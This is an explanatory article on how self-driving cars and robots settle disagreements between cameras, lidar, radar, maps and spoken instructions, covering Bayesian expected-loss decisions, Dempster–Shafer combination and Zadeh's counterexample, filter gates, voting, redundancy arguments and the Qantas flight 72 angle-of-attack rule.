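# How robots and self-driving cars act when their sensors, maps and instructions disagree

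## What the machine senses and how its sources come to disagree

Self-driving cars and autonomous robots choose their movements using cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar (which does so with radio waves), a stored map and, increasingly, instructions in ordinary language. Engineers call each kind of input a *modality*. *Fusion* combines several modalities into one estimate of the surroundings or into one action. Designers use several modalities because each makes up for weaknesses in the others, but modalities that overlap can also contradict each other. For example, lidar may detect an object where the camera image shows only asphalt, and the machine must still either move or stop.

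### What each source contributes

A camera records light, so it captures things designed for human eyes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, relies on cameras to read street signs and tell the color of traffic lights (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). But a single image contains no direct measurement of distance, so software has to infer it. In an account of its sixth-generation hardware, Waymo (2026) says that raindrops, road grime and ice interfere with ordinary car cameras, and that it builds cleaning systems into its own.

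Lidar measures the geometry of a scene by firing laser pulses and timing their echoes. The range is r = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time of the round trip. An echo from 30 meters away arrives after about 200 billionths of a second. Software places a point at that range along the direction of the beam, and many such points form a *point cloud*, a three-dimensional sketch of the scene. The range is correct only if the pulse travelled in a straight line and met something solid, and both conditions can fail in ordinary traffic, for example in fog. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four lidar systems in a fog chamber and reported major problems. They note that lidars usually operate at the limit of eye-safety regulations already, so a manufacturer cannot simply increase the laser's power.

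Radar measures distance and speed, and weather affects it much less than cameras or lidar. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, a survey from the robotaxi company Zoox (Sathyam and Li, 2025), reports that in fog and snow, camera images blur and lidar point clouds become sparse or noisy, while radar typically keeps detecting objects. Radar's spatial resolution is coarse, so an echo may show that something is ahead but not what it is or exactly where its edges are.

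A stored map records where lanes, signs and junctions were when someone last surveyed them. Automotive Dive reported that Waymo's cars match the map with live sensor data to work out their precise position. The map also gives the system a *map prior*, which is what it expects of a stretch of road before any sensor has covered it. Waymo treats its maps as one more input, a kind of memory that helps in poor visibility. Maps can go out of date, and even a new one does not show pedestrians or badly parked vans.

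An instruction in words supplies a goal. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "turn left at the next intersection". This instruction also contains an unchecked assumption that the next intersection has a left turn. The passenger may be wrong about that, and the car cannot detect the error from the words alone.

### From sensing to movement

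In the traditional design, a separate program handles each stage of driving. Perception software finds objects in the sensor data and places them, along with the car, on the map. Prediction software estimates where other road users will go. A planner picks a trajectory, meaning a series of positions for the next few seconds, and a controller turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Fusion often happens during perception, so the planner receives a single list of objects. Hu and colleagues criticize this design because errors in one stage carry into the next. For example, if the perception software mistakes a patch of spray for a car, the planner has to choose a path around it.

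A *foundation model* is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to a task such as driving or grasping objects. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems*, find such models all along the path: in perception, in planning, in decision-making and control, and in systems where one model covers the whole distance from sensor data to movement. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a foundation model that takes images and words and outputs movements. Hu and colleagues reduce it to one line:

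a = H(F(x))

Here x stands for the inputs: camera images, lidar points if the car has lidar, the words of the instruction, and the car's speed and steering angle. F is the large vision-language network, which merges these inputs into one internal representation. H converts that representation into the action a, which may be a set of future positions or direct commands to the steering, throttle and brake.

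This change makes it harder to investigate why a car ignored its lidar. The traditional design combines lidar and camera data at a point that an engineer can inspect. A VLA combines its sources inside F, where their relative influence depends on a huge number of values learned in training.

Hu and colleagues distinguish end-to-end VLAs from dual-system designs, in which a slow vision-language model gives guidance and a fast planner computes the trajectory. Waymo describes a similar division in its own cars in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A "sensor fusion encoder", a trained network built for quick reactions, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time, while a vision-language model works from camera data and handles rare scenes. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around even though the lanes around the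 fire may be physically clear. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the fast part is for moments such as an object appearing from behind a parked car. By Waymo's description, the two parts receive different data, so a cloud of vapor that shows up only in the lidar returns would reach the encoder but not the vision-language model.

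Foundation models can also introduce a contradiction, even when every sensor is working perfectly, by hallucinating, or producing content that their input does not support. Wu and colleagues list "ghost objects" among the results of hallucination and name phantom braking as a consequence on the road.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Sometimes a source provides almost no data. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) describes a machine that sprays test vehicles repeatably. One lidar, which lacked its rotating housing, lost 96% of its measurable points compared with clear conditions after a thin film of water settled in front of the optics. This kind of loss becomes a contradiction if the software treats "no echo" as "nothing there" while the camera image contains a truck. The loss is at least easy to detect, since a program can count the points that arrive.

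*Sensor degradation* is harder to catch because the sensor keeps sending data, but the data are misleading. *SemanticSpray++* (2024) contains recordings from a car following another vehicle over a wet surface at 50 to 130 km/h, with a gap of 20 to 30 meters. In some of them, sunlight hit the camera directly or reflected off the wet road, overexposing part of the image and hiding the vehicle ahead. A program that checked only whether images were arriving would have found nothing wrong. A lidar or radar on the same car could still locate the vehicle correctly.

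Healthy sensors can also disagree because they respond to different physics. Suppose a laser pulse travels 10 meters to a mirrored shopfront, bounces off and hits a pedestrian 6 meters from the glass. The echo returns by the same route, so the sensor computes a range of 16 meters and the software places the pedestrian 6 meters behind the mirror. *MirrorGuard* (2026) explains that the points from an extended object land together at its mirror image, giving the phantom a coherent shape, and that the software receives them as ordinary returns because real laser pulses produced them. The camera captures the same reflection, but its image also shows the surrounding shopfront, which a vision network may recognize.

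Glass poses a different problem because it reflects part of the light and lets part of it through. The last echo of a pulse may come from an obstacle behind the pane, according to *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans* (2024), so a robot that keeps only the last echo may have no record of a glass door. *3DRef* (2024) reports that reflections in glass and mirrors can also add "phantom" walls to a robot's floor map, and that cameras have trouble with such surfaces too. A stationary lidar with a full 360-degree view can sometimes identify a reflection by finding the real object in the same scan. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) explains that this rarely works for cars because automotive lidars typically cover only 80 to 120 degrees and move constantly, so the object and its reflection seldom appear together.

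Spray also causes physical disagreement, because the lidar correctly detects reflected light. In tests for *All Weather Perception* (2016), the water behind a moving car produced dozens of phantom objects over several car-lengths, while the software failed to track the actual car reliably. The radar was unaffected. Heavy spray also clouds the camera lens, so a wet road can degrade one sensor while causing a physical disagreement that cleaning the lens would not fix.

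An out-of-date map can contradict the sensors even when they all agree with one another. Waymo says its cars must detect sudden detours and temporary stop signs as they drive. If a road crew put up a stop sign this morning, the map still shows an uncontrolled junction while the camera shows the sign. The car should trust the newer evidence, which is an easy decision on a clear day. But the map is most useful in poor visibility, which is also when the sensors are least able to correct it.

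Finally, in a *premise conflict*, an instruction assumes something false about the scene or asks for something impossible. For example, a passenger might tell the car to turn left at the next intersection, where the only side road goes right, or a person might tell a household robot to fetch the red cup from a table where the only cup is blue. Better sensors will not resolve such a conflict, because the error is in the instruction.

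### Learned fusion and engineered arbitration

Some part of the system has to settle these disagreements. In *learned fusion*, a network learns from examples how much weight to give each modality. In *engineered arbitration*, written rules or formulas decide which source or proposed action prevails. Approaches range from an end-to-end VLA with no downstream check, at the learned end, to a written rule that brakes for any lidar object within a certain distance, regardless of what the camera shows, at the engineered end.

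Most real designs, even small ones, mix trained components with rules that people chose. In *Towards Robust 3D Object Detection In Rainy Conditions* (2023), a trained network first deletes the lidar points that it classifies as spray. A later step uses radar targets to filter out ghost objects that remain. People chose to let radar overrule lidar in that step. This suits spray, which radar hardly registers, but it would be a bad choice for a solid object that returns a weak radar echo.

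Commercial systems combine learned networks and rules on a larger scale. Waymo places a separate validation layer after its trained models to check every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. This layer is itself something of a hybrid, since Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says that it incorporates reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. NVIDIA sells a driving platform with two parallel sets of software, an end-to-end one that runs a VLA and a safety-certified one for perception and planning. The companies' own descriptions show that both systems use networks and rules, but they do not include how often the rules overrule the network, so they are not enough to place either system on the range.

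### When the car cannot carry on, and how to test it

*Fallback* is what the system does when it can no longer carry on as planned. It aims for a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be completed" (engineering standard SAE J3016, quoted in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors*, 2019). A disagreement between sources does not automatically start a fallback. Under the ISO definition reproduced in Connected Automated Driving's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), a fallback starts when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for or has a failure that affects its driving. Neither case clearly fits a working lidar and a working camera that disagree about a mirror, so a designer has to decide when a disagreement counts as a failure.

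Measured performance depends on the test. In an *open-loop* test, the system proposes a trajectory for recorded data, and the evaluator measures how far it is from the path the human driver took. Hu and colleagues quote an average gap of 0.69 meters for UniAD, a well-known driving network that doesn't use language, and 0.31 meters for Drive-R1, a newer model that does. This gap measures how closely a system imitates the human driver, but not what would have happened if the car had followed its own plan.

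A *closed-loop test* lets each action change what the system senses afterwards, usually in a simulator. Waymo compares open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. The difference is large when sensors conflict, because a recording can't show the effects of slowing down. A car that slows down gets more lidar sweeps and camera frames before it reaches the disputed spot, which may resolve the disagreement, but it may also get hit from behind.

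### A running example: the object that only the lidar detects

A car could be driving down a city street on a cold morning when its lidar shows a roughly person-sized object in the lane ahead, but its camera shows clear road. The map shows an open lane, and the car's instruction is to continue. It has no radar reading to help resolve the disagreement.

*All Weather Perception* documents exhaust and steam plumes that are barely visible to people and cameras but return a strong lidar signal. In one recording, the software at first grouped a plume with the vehicle that had emitted it. The vehicle then drove off through a green light, leaving the plume behind, and the software grouped the plume's points into both a person-sized and a car-sized object. *Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds* (2022) calls a cloud that an accelerating car leaves behind "isolated gas exhaust"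 and treats detecting it as a separate problem.

So the object may be vapor, in which case the camera is right and braking hard would put the people in the car behind at risk. But it may equally be a pedestrian whom glare has erased from the image, as it erased a whole vehicle in *SemanticSpray++*. Then the lidar is right, and carrying on could kill someone. The four inputs are the same in both cases. Counting three sources for going ahead and one against would be misleading, because the map dates from before this morning and the passenger who said "continue" may not have been looking at the road. Neither has any bearing on whether a person is standing in the lane now. That leaves one lidar against one camera, and two possible mistakes with very different consequences.

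## Choosing an action from contradictory evidence

When a car's lidar detects an object but its camera image shows clear road, the right action depends on how likely it is that something is there and how bad each mistake would be. The car can calculate the probability with Bayes' rule, then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The error rates and losses in the worked example below are illustrative.

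### How likely is the object?

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The calculation starts from the odds that a stretch of lane contains an object before any sensor has covered it. It then multiplies them by one *likelihood ratio* per sensor:

odds after = odds before × lidar ratio × camera ratio

Each ratio compares how often the sensor gives this result when an object is there with how often it gives the same result when nothing is there.

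Suppose that one stretch of lane in 1,000 contains an object, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. The lidar detects 98% of objects and falsely reports one in 0.1% of empty stretches, so the likelihood ratio for a lidar detection is 0.98/0.001 = 980. The camera has the same false-report rate but misses 10% of objects, so the likelihood ratio for a clear camera image is 0.1/0.999, or about 0.1.

1/999 × 980 × 0.1 ≈ 0.098

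Odds of 0.098 are a probability of 0.098/1.098, or about 0.09. The lidar rarely makes a false report, but real objects are just as rare in this example, so a lidar detection alone would mean only about a 50% chance of an object. The camera shows a clear road, which lowers that chance to about 9%.

### What should the car do about it?

A car should sometimes brake for an object that is probably not there. The expected loss of an action is the sum of the loss from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a collision has a loss of 1,000. Hard braking prevents the collision but has a loss of 10, mainly because of the risk of being hit from behind. Gentle slowing has a loss of 1 and removes 80% of the expected loss from a collision. If the probability that the object is there is 0.09, the expected loss is 0.09 × 1,000 = 90 for carrying on, 1 + 0.2 × 90 = 19 for slowing gently,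 and 10 for braking hard. The car should brake hard because that has the lowest expected loss, even though there is a 91% chance that nothing is there.

The same two sensor results should be weighed differently when conditions change. In glare, the camera misses 60% of objects, so its report of a clear road is weak evidence. In spray, the lidar reports a false object 5% of the time, so its detection is weak evidence.

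| Conditions | Chance of an object | Carry on | Slow gently | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.09 | 90 | 19 | **10** |
| Glare | 0.37 | 370 | 75 | **10** |
| Spray | 0.002 | 2 | **1.4** | 10 |

A car should not always follow the same sensor. If it always followed its lidar, it would brake hard in the spray, with about seven times the expected loss of slowing gently, and if it always followed its camera, it would carry on in the glare, with 37 times the expected loss of braking. Given these losses, the car should carry on when the probability of an obstacle is below 0.00125, brake hard when it is above 0.045, and slow gently in between.

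These thresholds depend on the traffic. If a truck is following closely and hard braking has a penalty of 100, gentle slowing becomes the best choice in clear conditions, even though the evidence about the object has not changed.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) describes an emergency braking system with similar options of no, light or maximum braking. It chooses between them using the time to collision and an index of how safe a human driver would be. If it does not detect the obstacle, it does not brake. This is simpler than the calculation above because the system must treat a 9% chance of a person as either a detection or no detection.

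Recorded driving data also suggest that a car should not always favor the same sensor when its camera and lidar disagree. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Only the lidar detector found 22.4% of the objects, and only the camera detector found 8.6%. The share found only by the camera detector was 16.8% for traffic cones but 2.9% for trucks. It was highest at 10 to 30 meters, where lidar points are already sparse but the image is still detailed enough to show small objects.

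### When the error rates are wrong

The calculation is reliable only if its error rates fit the current conditions. A car that used its clear-weather rates in the spray would put the chance of an object at 0.09 instead of 0.002, and would brake hard for water. If it kept using the spray rates after the road had dried, it would only slow gently when it should brake.

Even a small error in the estimated false-report rate can change which action is best. In the clear-weather example, hard braking stops being the best choice once the lidar's false-report rate rises from 0.1% to just over 0.2%. Exhaust plumes could easily double the rate on a cold morning like the one in the example. Engineers would also struggle to measure the difference, since 1,000 observations of empty road would contain about one false report at the lower rate and two at the higher one. They would need many thousands of observations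 for each kind of weather.

Engineers can estimate each sensor's reliability under particular conditions instead of using one average. Cao and colleagues estimate how reliable the camera and lidar are in each patch of ground around the car, based on the patch's distance and direction from the car and the density of lidar points there. But their estimate covers only how often each sensor detects real objects, not how often it reports objects that aren't there, so it would not correct the mistake in the spray.

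An extra sensor can add risk if the car gives its data too much weight. If the car uses its sensors' true error rates and has time to process the data, another sensor cannot raise the expected loss from its best choice, because the car can assign useless data a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Errors that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the sensors err independently, both when an object is there and when it isn't. A shared cause of error breaks this assumption, and the resulting error is largest when the sensors agree. If both sensors in the clear-weather example detect something, the calculation gives a probability of 0.999 that an object is there. But if half of each sensor's false reports come from causes that affect both at once, such as a reflection in a shop window, both sensors report the same false object 0.05% of the time instead of 0.0001%, and the probability falls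 to 0.64. Similarly, if the camera misses everything that the lidar misses, both sensors miss an object ten times as often as the calculation assumes.

Errors shared by both sensors have a smaller effect when the sensors disagree, and can even make a report from only one of them more credible. If half of the lidar's false reports also show up in the camera, the probability that a lidar-only report is correct rises from 0.09 to 0.16, and the car should still brake hard.

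Designers have a strong incentive to assume that sensing systems fail independently. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of one accident per billion hours from sensing mistakes or other failures. Checking this directly would take over a billion hours of driving, or recordings from 3.3 million cars over a year. But if two independent systems each failed once in about 30,000 hours, they would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. According to the paper, fog and heavy rain affect both camera and lidar but cause different mistakes, because the camera might miss an object while the lidar might detect one that isn't there.

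Camera and lidar detectors can miss the same object for reasons other than weather, such as when it is behind a parked van. In Cao and colleagues' data, the camera detector missed 53.6% of objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If their errors were independent, 21.3% of objects would have escaped both detectors, but 31.2% did. Part of the gap comes from combining near and far objects, since both detectors have trouble with distant ones. Even within 10 meters, though, 5.2% of objects escaped both, compared with the 2.9% expected if errors were independent. All these percentages overstate how often the detectors failed to notice objects, because the test counted a badly placed detection as a miss.

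The software may also share weaknesses. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examined correlated errors in redundant image networks and warned against assuming that errors are independent, even when the networks use different sources of data. Its tests did not cover physically different sensors such as cameras and lidar, so the warning is weaker for them. Still, two networks trained on data from the same drives may both lack examples of the same unusual object.

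*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" ones, in which several causes interact. The faults include timing mismatches between sensors. When a vehicle travels at 15 meters per second, a mismatch of a tenth of a second can put a parked car's position in the lidar data 1.5 meters from its position in the camera data, so the sensors seem to disagree although both detected the car correctly. According to the paper, fusion can also hide the effects of a bad sensor without identifying which sensor is bad.

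### Errors that persist, and the value of a second look

An error can also persist from one frame to the next. Suppose the car repeats the clear-weather calculation a tenth of a second later with the same sensor results. Multiplying by the same ratios again raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.91, and a third frame raises it to 0.999. But if an exhaust plume caused the first detection, it will probably cause the next two as well.

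For the second frame, the car should instead use the rate at which each error repeats. If 90% of false lidar detections recur, a second detection has a ratio of only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. If a camera that has missed an object misses it again 80% of the time, a second image showing no object has a ratio of about 0.8. Together, these ratios barely change the probability, from 0.09 to 0.08.

Long runs of missed detections are much more likely when the cause of the misses persists. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's software loses track of the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability of 14 in a row would be one in 100 trillion. But if low sun blinds the camera for 14 frames, 14 consecutive misses are almost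 certain.

Averages can hide this danger. In the vehicle-following experiments of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), collisions fell as the detection rate for the vehicle ahead rose to about 75%, but higher rates didn't reduce them further. The car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if each gap between detections was short enough. *The missing link* (2021) makes a similar point about safety cases, the documented arguments that a system is safe enough. Detectors work frame by frame, while hazards often come from sequences of errors. For example, repeated errors in an oncoming vehicle's position can make the car misjudge that vehicle's speed and turn left in front of it.

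A second look is therefore most useful when something has changed since the first. The car may get closer, see the spot from another angle or wait for the plume to drift. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) applies this to a robot that can move around an object before deciding what it is. The method adds a penalty for moving to the expected penalty for a wrong decision, and it accounts for correlation between views.

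The same approach works for the car. Suppose it slows gently, at a penalty of 1, and a second look then shows for certain whether the object is real. If it is, the car brakes hard, with a 5% chance of being too late. The expected penalty is 1 + 0.09 × (10 + 0.05 × 1,000) = 6.4, which is lower than the penalty of 10 for braking hard at once. If the chance of being too late is 10%, the expected penalty rises to about 11 and the car should brake hard immediately. The car also has no reason to wait if the second look would only repeat the first.

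Confirming an object takes time. In one test in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), a crossing object appears in three scans, at ten scans per second, before its track counts as valid. A car at 50 km/h covers about 4 meters in those 0.3 seconds, leaving less room to stop. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) describes a planner that can start reacting before an object is confirmed. If a possible phantom is far enough away that the car need not act at once, the planner weights the penalties for two maneuvers by the object's probability of existing and the detector's error rates. The car then responds smoothly, without braking hard.

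### Dempster–Shafer combination

The odds calculation needs a starting probability and error rates, which a designer may not know. Dempster–Shafer theory, which grew out of work by the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. Each source divides a total *mass* of 1 among sets of possibilities. A lidar might put 0.9 on "object" and leave 0.1 uncommitted by putting it on "object or clear road". The *belief* in a possibility is the mass committed to it, and its *plausibility* is all the mass that does not rule it out.

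Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other. It assigns each product to the elements that the two masses' sets share. If the sets share no elements, the product is added to the conflict, K. The rule discards K and divides the remaining products by 1 − K so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the camera assigns 0.6 to "clear road" and 0.4 to "don't know". The products are 0.36 for an object, 0.06 for clear road and 0.04 for "don't know", and the conflict is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Dividing by 0.46, the sum of the three products, gives a belief of 0.78 in the object and a plausibility of 0.87. The belief is far above the 0.09 from Bayes' rule, partly because the calculation leaves out how rare objects are. The designer would have to add that as another piece of evidence.

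### Zadeh's counterexample and the replies

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticized the rule in a 1979 memo with an example about two doctors. In the version given in R Project's *Zadeh Example*, one doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumor, while the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their values for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by the 0.0001 that remains. This makes the tumor certain, although both doctors considered it very unlikely.

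If a car's software assigns weights of 0.99 to a pedestrian and 0.01 to a plastic bag from the lidar data, and 0.99 to clear road and 0.01 to a bag from the camera data, Dempster's rule gives the bag a combined weight of 1, meaning certainty. The car might then drive straight on.

One reply is that the inputs are at fault. Each doctor gives zero to the other's main diagnosis, and no later evidence can raise a zero. Bayes' rule also makes the tumor certain if we treat these figures as likelihoods and start with equal odds. The standard remedy is *discounting*, which moves some of each source's mass to "don't know". If we move 10% from each doctor, the tumor falls from 1 to about 0.01, while meningitis and concussion get about 0.47 each. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting beforehand cannot solve every such problem. The objection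 is fair, but no real sensor justifies a zero, so discounting still makes sense for a car.

R Project also describes a 2005 reply by R. Haenni, who blamed the way Zadeh modeled the situation. In R Project's own reworking, each doctor considers only two diseases, and the patient may have any disease that either doctor considers. Meningitis and concussion then each have a plausibility of 0.99, and the tumor has 0.02. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified problem, because Zadeh's diagnoses exclude one another but Haenni's first solution lets them overlap.

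Zadeh's own argument was about when the rule applies. In *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986), he recast the theory in terms of database tables. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a 1980s text posted online in 2013, describe a table with one row per individual and one column per source. They allow combination only if some such table could have produced both sets of masses without the sources contradicting each other in any row. The two doctors' masses fail this test, so the rule should give no answer. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a reply from the same period, offers a different table model in which Zadeh's restriction does not affect the rule.

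Shafer requires "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Critics complained that he offered only intuition for judging whether bodies of evidence are distinct. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, answers that Bayesian conditioning requires the same kind of judgment. So switching to his theory does not remove the shared-cause problem.

Other researchers changed how they handle the conflict. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* and *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compare several rules on a version of the example with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01, which makes the conflict 0.99. Dempster's rule again makes the tumor certain, while the other three rules in the table below assign only 0.01 to the tumor alone.

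| Rule | Where the conflicting 0.99 goes |
|---|---|
| Dempster | Nowhere; the tumor's 0.01 grows to 1 |
| Smets | To "none of these" |
| Yager | To "any of the three" |
| Dubois–Prade | 0.81 to "meningitis or concussion", 0.09 to each pair that includes the tumor |

Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh’s Example*, used a circuit to test Dempster's rule. Two sets of currents representing the doctors' opinions fed three lamps, and in a simulation the combined shares were about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. They concluded that Dempster's rule disagrees with physical fusion. This is weak evidence against the rule because currents in such a circuit add, so the design more or less guaranteed an average.

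For the car with the possible plastic bag, Yager's rule puts almost all the mass on "pedestrian, bag or clear road", so the chance of a pedestrian could be anything from zero to nearly one. A planner that assumes the worst will brake hard, which is much safer than being certain that the object is a bag. But it will also brake hard in spray whenever the lidar and camera contradict each other this strongly. In the same spray, a planner using the odds calculation, with its 5% false-report rate for the lidar, only slows the car gently.

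## Written rules for combining sensors

Bayes' rule and Dempster's rule both need numbers that engineers can rarely measure for every kind of weather. Many working systems therefore rely on simpler written rules. They discard a measurement that looks wrong, take a vote among the sensors, or follow a sensor chosen in advance when the sensors disagree.

### Rejecting a surprising measurement

A Kalman filter tracks an object by predicting where it will be and then correcting the prediction with a measurement. Suppose the filter predicts that the car ahead is 40 meters away, and the lidar then measures 42 meters. The filter moves its estimate part of the way toward the measurement:

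new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P/(P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction, a measure of how uncertain it is, and R is the variance of the sensor. If P is 0.36 and R is 0.64, then K is 0.36 and the new estimate is 40.72 meters.

Before making the correction, the filter can apply a test called a *gate*:

d² = (measurement − prediction)² / (P + R)

It rejects the measurement if d² is above a threshold, commonly 9, which corresponds to three standard deviations. Here P + R is 1, so a reading of 42 meters gives a d² of 4 and is accepted, while a reading of 44 meters gives 16 and is rejected. If the errors follow a bell curve, this threshold also rejects about 0.27% of good measurements, or about one every 37 seconds at ten measurements per second.

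A surprising measurement may still be correct. If the car ahead brakes hard, the true readings can fall outside the gate while the filter keeps predicting a steady speed. P grows with each rejection, so the gate eventually widens enough to accept the true readings, but the delay leaves the self-driving car less time to react.

A gate can also miss a large error that builds up slowly. Suppose a fault makes the lidar reading drift by half a meter per scan, while P and R stay the same. The estimate follows the readings, so the gap between prediction and measurement levels off at 0.5/0.36, or about 1.4 meters, well inside the 3-meter limit. After 20 scans the gate has rejected nothing, although the reading is wrong by 10 meters and the estimate by about 9.

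A gate also does not help with an object that has just appeared, such as the person-sized shape that only the lidar detects on a cold morning, because the filter has no prediction to compare it with.

### Voting

A system with three sensors that measure the same quantity can use the median reading. If the readings are 2, 3 and 50, the median is 3. However wrong one sensor is, the median stays within the range of the other two readings.

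For yes-or-no reports, the equivalent is a two-out-of-three vote. If each sensor errs independently with probability p, the vote is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.001, that is about three in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, the probability rises to about one in 10,000, more than 30 times as high.

*Sensor Monoculture is a Terrible Idea* (2021), an opinion column in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, argues that a car with only two signals cannot assume either is correct when they disagree and must hand control back to the driver, whereas a car with three can rely on any two that agree. But a driverless car has no driver to hand over to, and a car with two conflicting signals can still choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Relying on any two that agree can also fail when the three sensors are different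 instruments, such as a camera, a lidar and a radar. In low sun, the camera may miss a pedestrian whose radar echo is also weak, and the car would then reject the lidar's correct detection.

A majority vote also treats missing a pedestrian and detecting one who isn't there as equally bad. A designer can change that by letting a single sensor trigger braking, but the car will then brake for every exhaust plume the lidar picks up.

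### Fixed priority by condition

A priority rule specifies which sensor the car should rely on in each condition. For example, radar might take priority over lidar in spray, lidar might take priority over the camera in low sun, and the camera might always determine the color of a traffic light. Such rules are quick to run and easy to explain, but they only work if the car recognizes the condition correctly. If its rain detector flickers on and off, the car may switch between sensors several times a second, and an object that only one of them detects will keep disappearing and reappearing.

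Conditions also occur together. When low sun shines on a wet road, the system should trust the lidar more under the glare rule but less under the spray rule. The designer needs a separate entry for this combination, and ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations.

### Two complete pictures

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, keeps the data from its sensors separate for longer. In a design it calls True Redundancy, the cameras alone produce one full picture of the surroundings, while radar and lidar produce another. According to Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, Mobileye fuses only the radar and lidar data, compares the result with the cameras' output, and runs the camera data through two algorithms.

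Using two separate channels is appealing partly because they seem much easier to validate. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a paper from Mobileye, argues that engineers need only show that each channel fails no more than once in about 30,000 hours, instead of testing the whole car for a billion hours.

This depends on the errors being independent, or close to it. If each channel fails with probability p in a given hour, the probability that both fail is c × p², where c is 1 for independent errors. In the nuScenes comparison by Cao and colleagues, c was about 1.5 for all objects and 1.8 within 10 meters. A factor of two would weaken the argument only slightly.

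But those figures describe ordinary misses, which were very common in that test, and c could be far higher for rare, serious failures. Suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that makes both channels fail, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Both channels then fail together about once in 3 million hours, which makes c about 300. Shared failures show up only when both channels run on the same scenes, so testing the channels separately would not reveal them. Measuring them directly would take about as much driving as the billion-hour test that the argument was meant to avoid.

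The car also needs a rule for when the two pictures differ. If it brakes for anything in either picture, it misses fewer objects but also brakes for every false detection in both. If it brakes only for objects that appear in both pictures, it misses any object that is missing from even one of them.

### How spikes got past the filter on Qantas flight 72

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the dive partly to a rule for combining three readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle gets too high, so the flight computers push the nose down when they calculate that the angle is too high.

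For most measurements, the computers used the median of three units. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains why Airbus made an exception for this one. Sensor 1 was on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slipped sideways, sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were both temporarily wrong, and the software rejected the correct one. Airbus then wrote a new rule:

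1. Normally, use the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limit how fast the result can change.
2. Compare all three readings with their median 25 times a second. If sensor 1 or 2 is too far from the median, hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a reading stays too far off for more than one second, ignore that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, use the average of the current readings once, with no limit on the change and no comparison with the median. Then return to step 1.

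Airbus included step 4 because it considered 1.2 seconds the longest time that the aircraft could rely on an old value while maneuvering.

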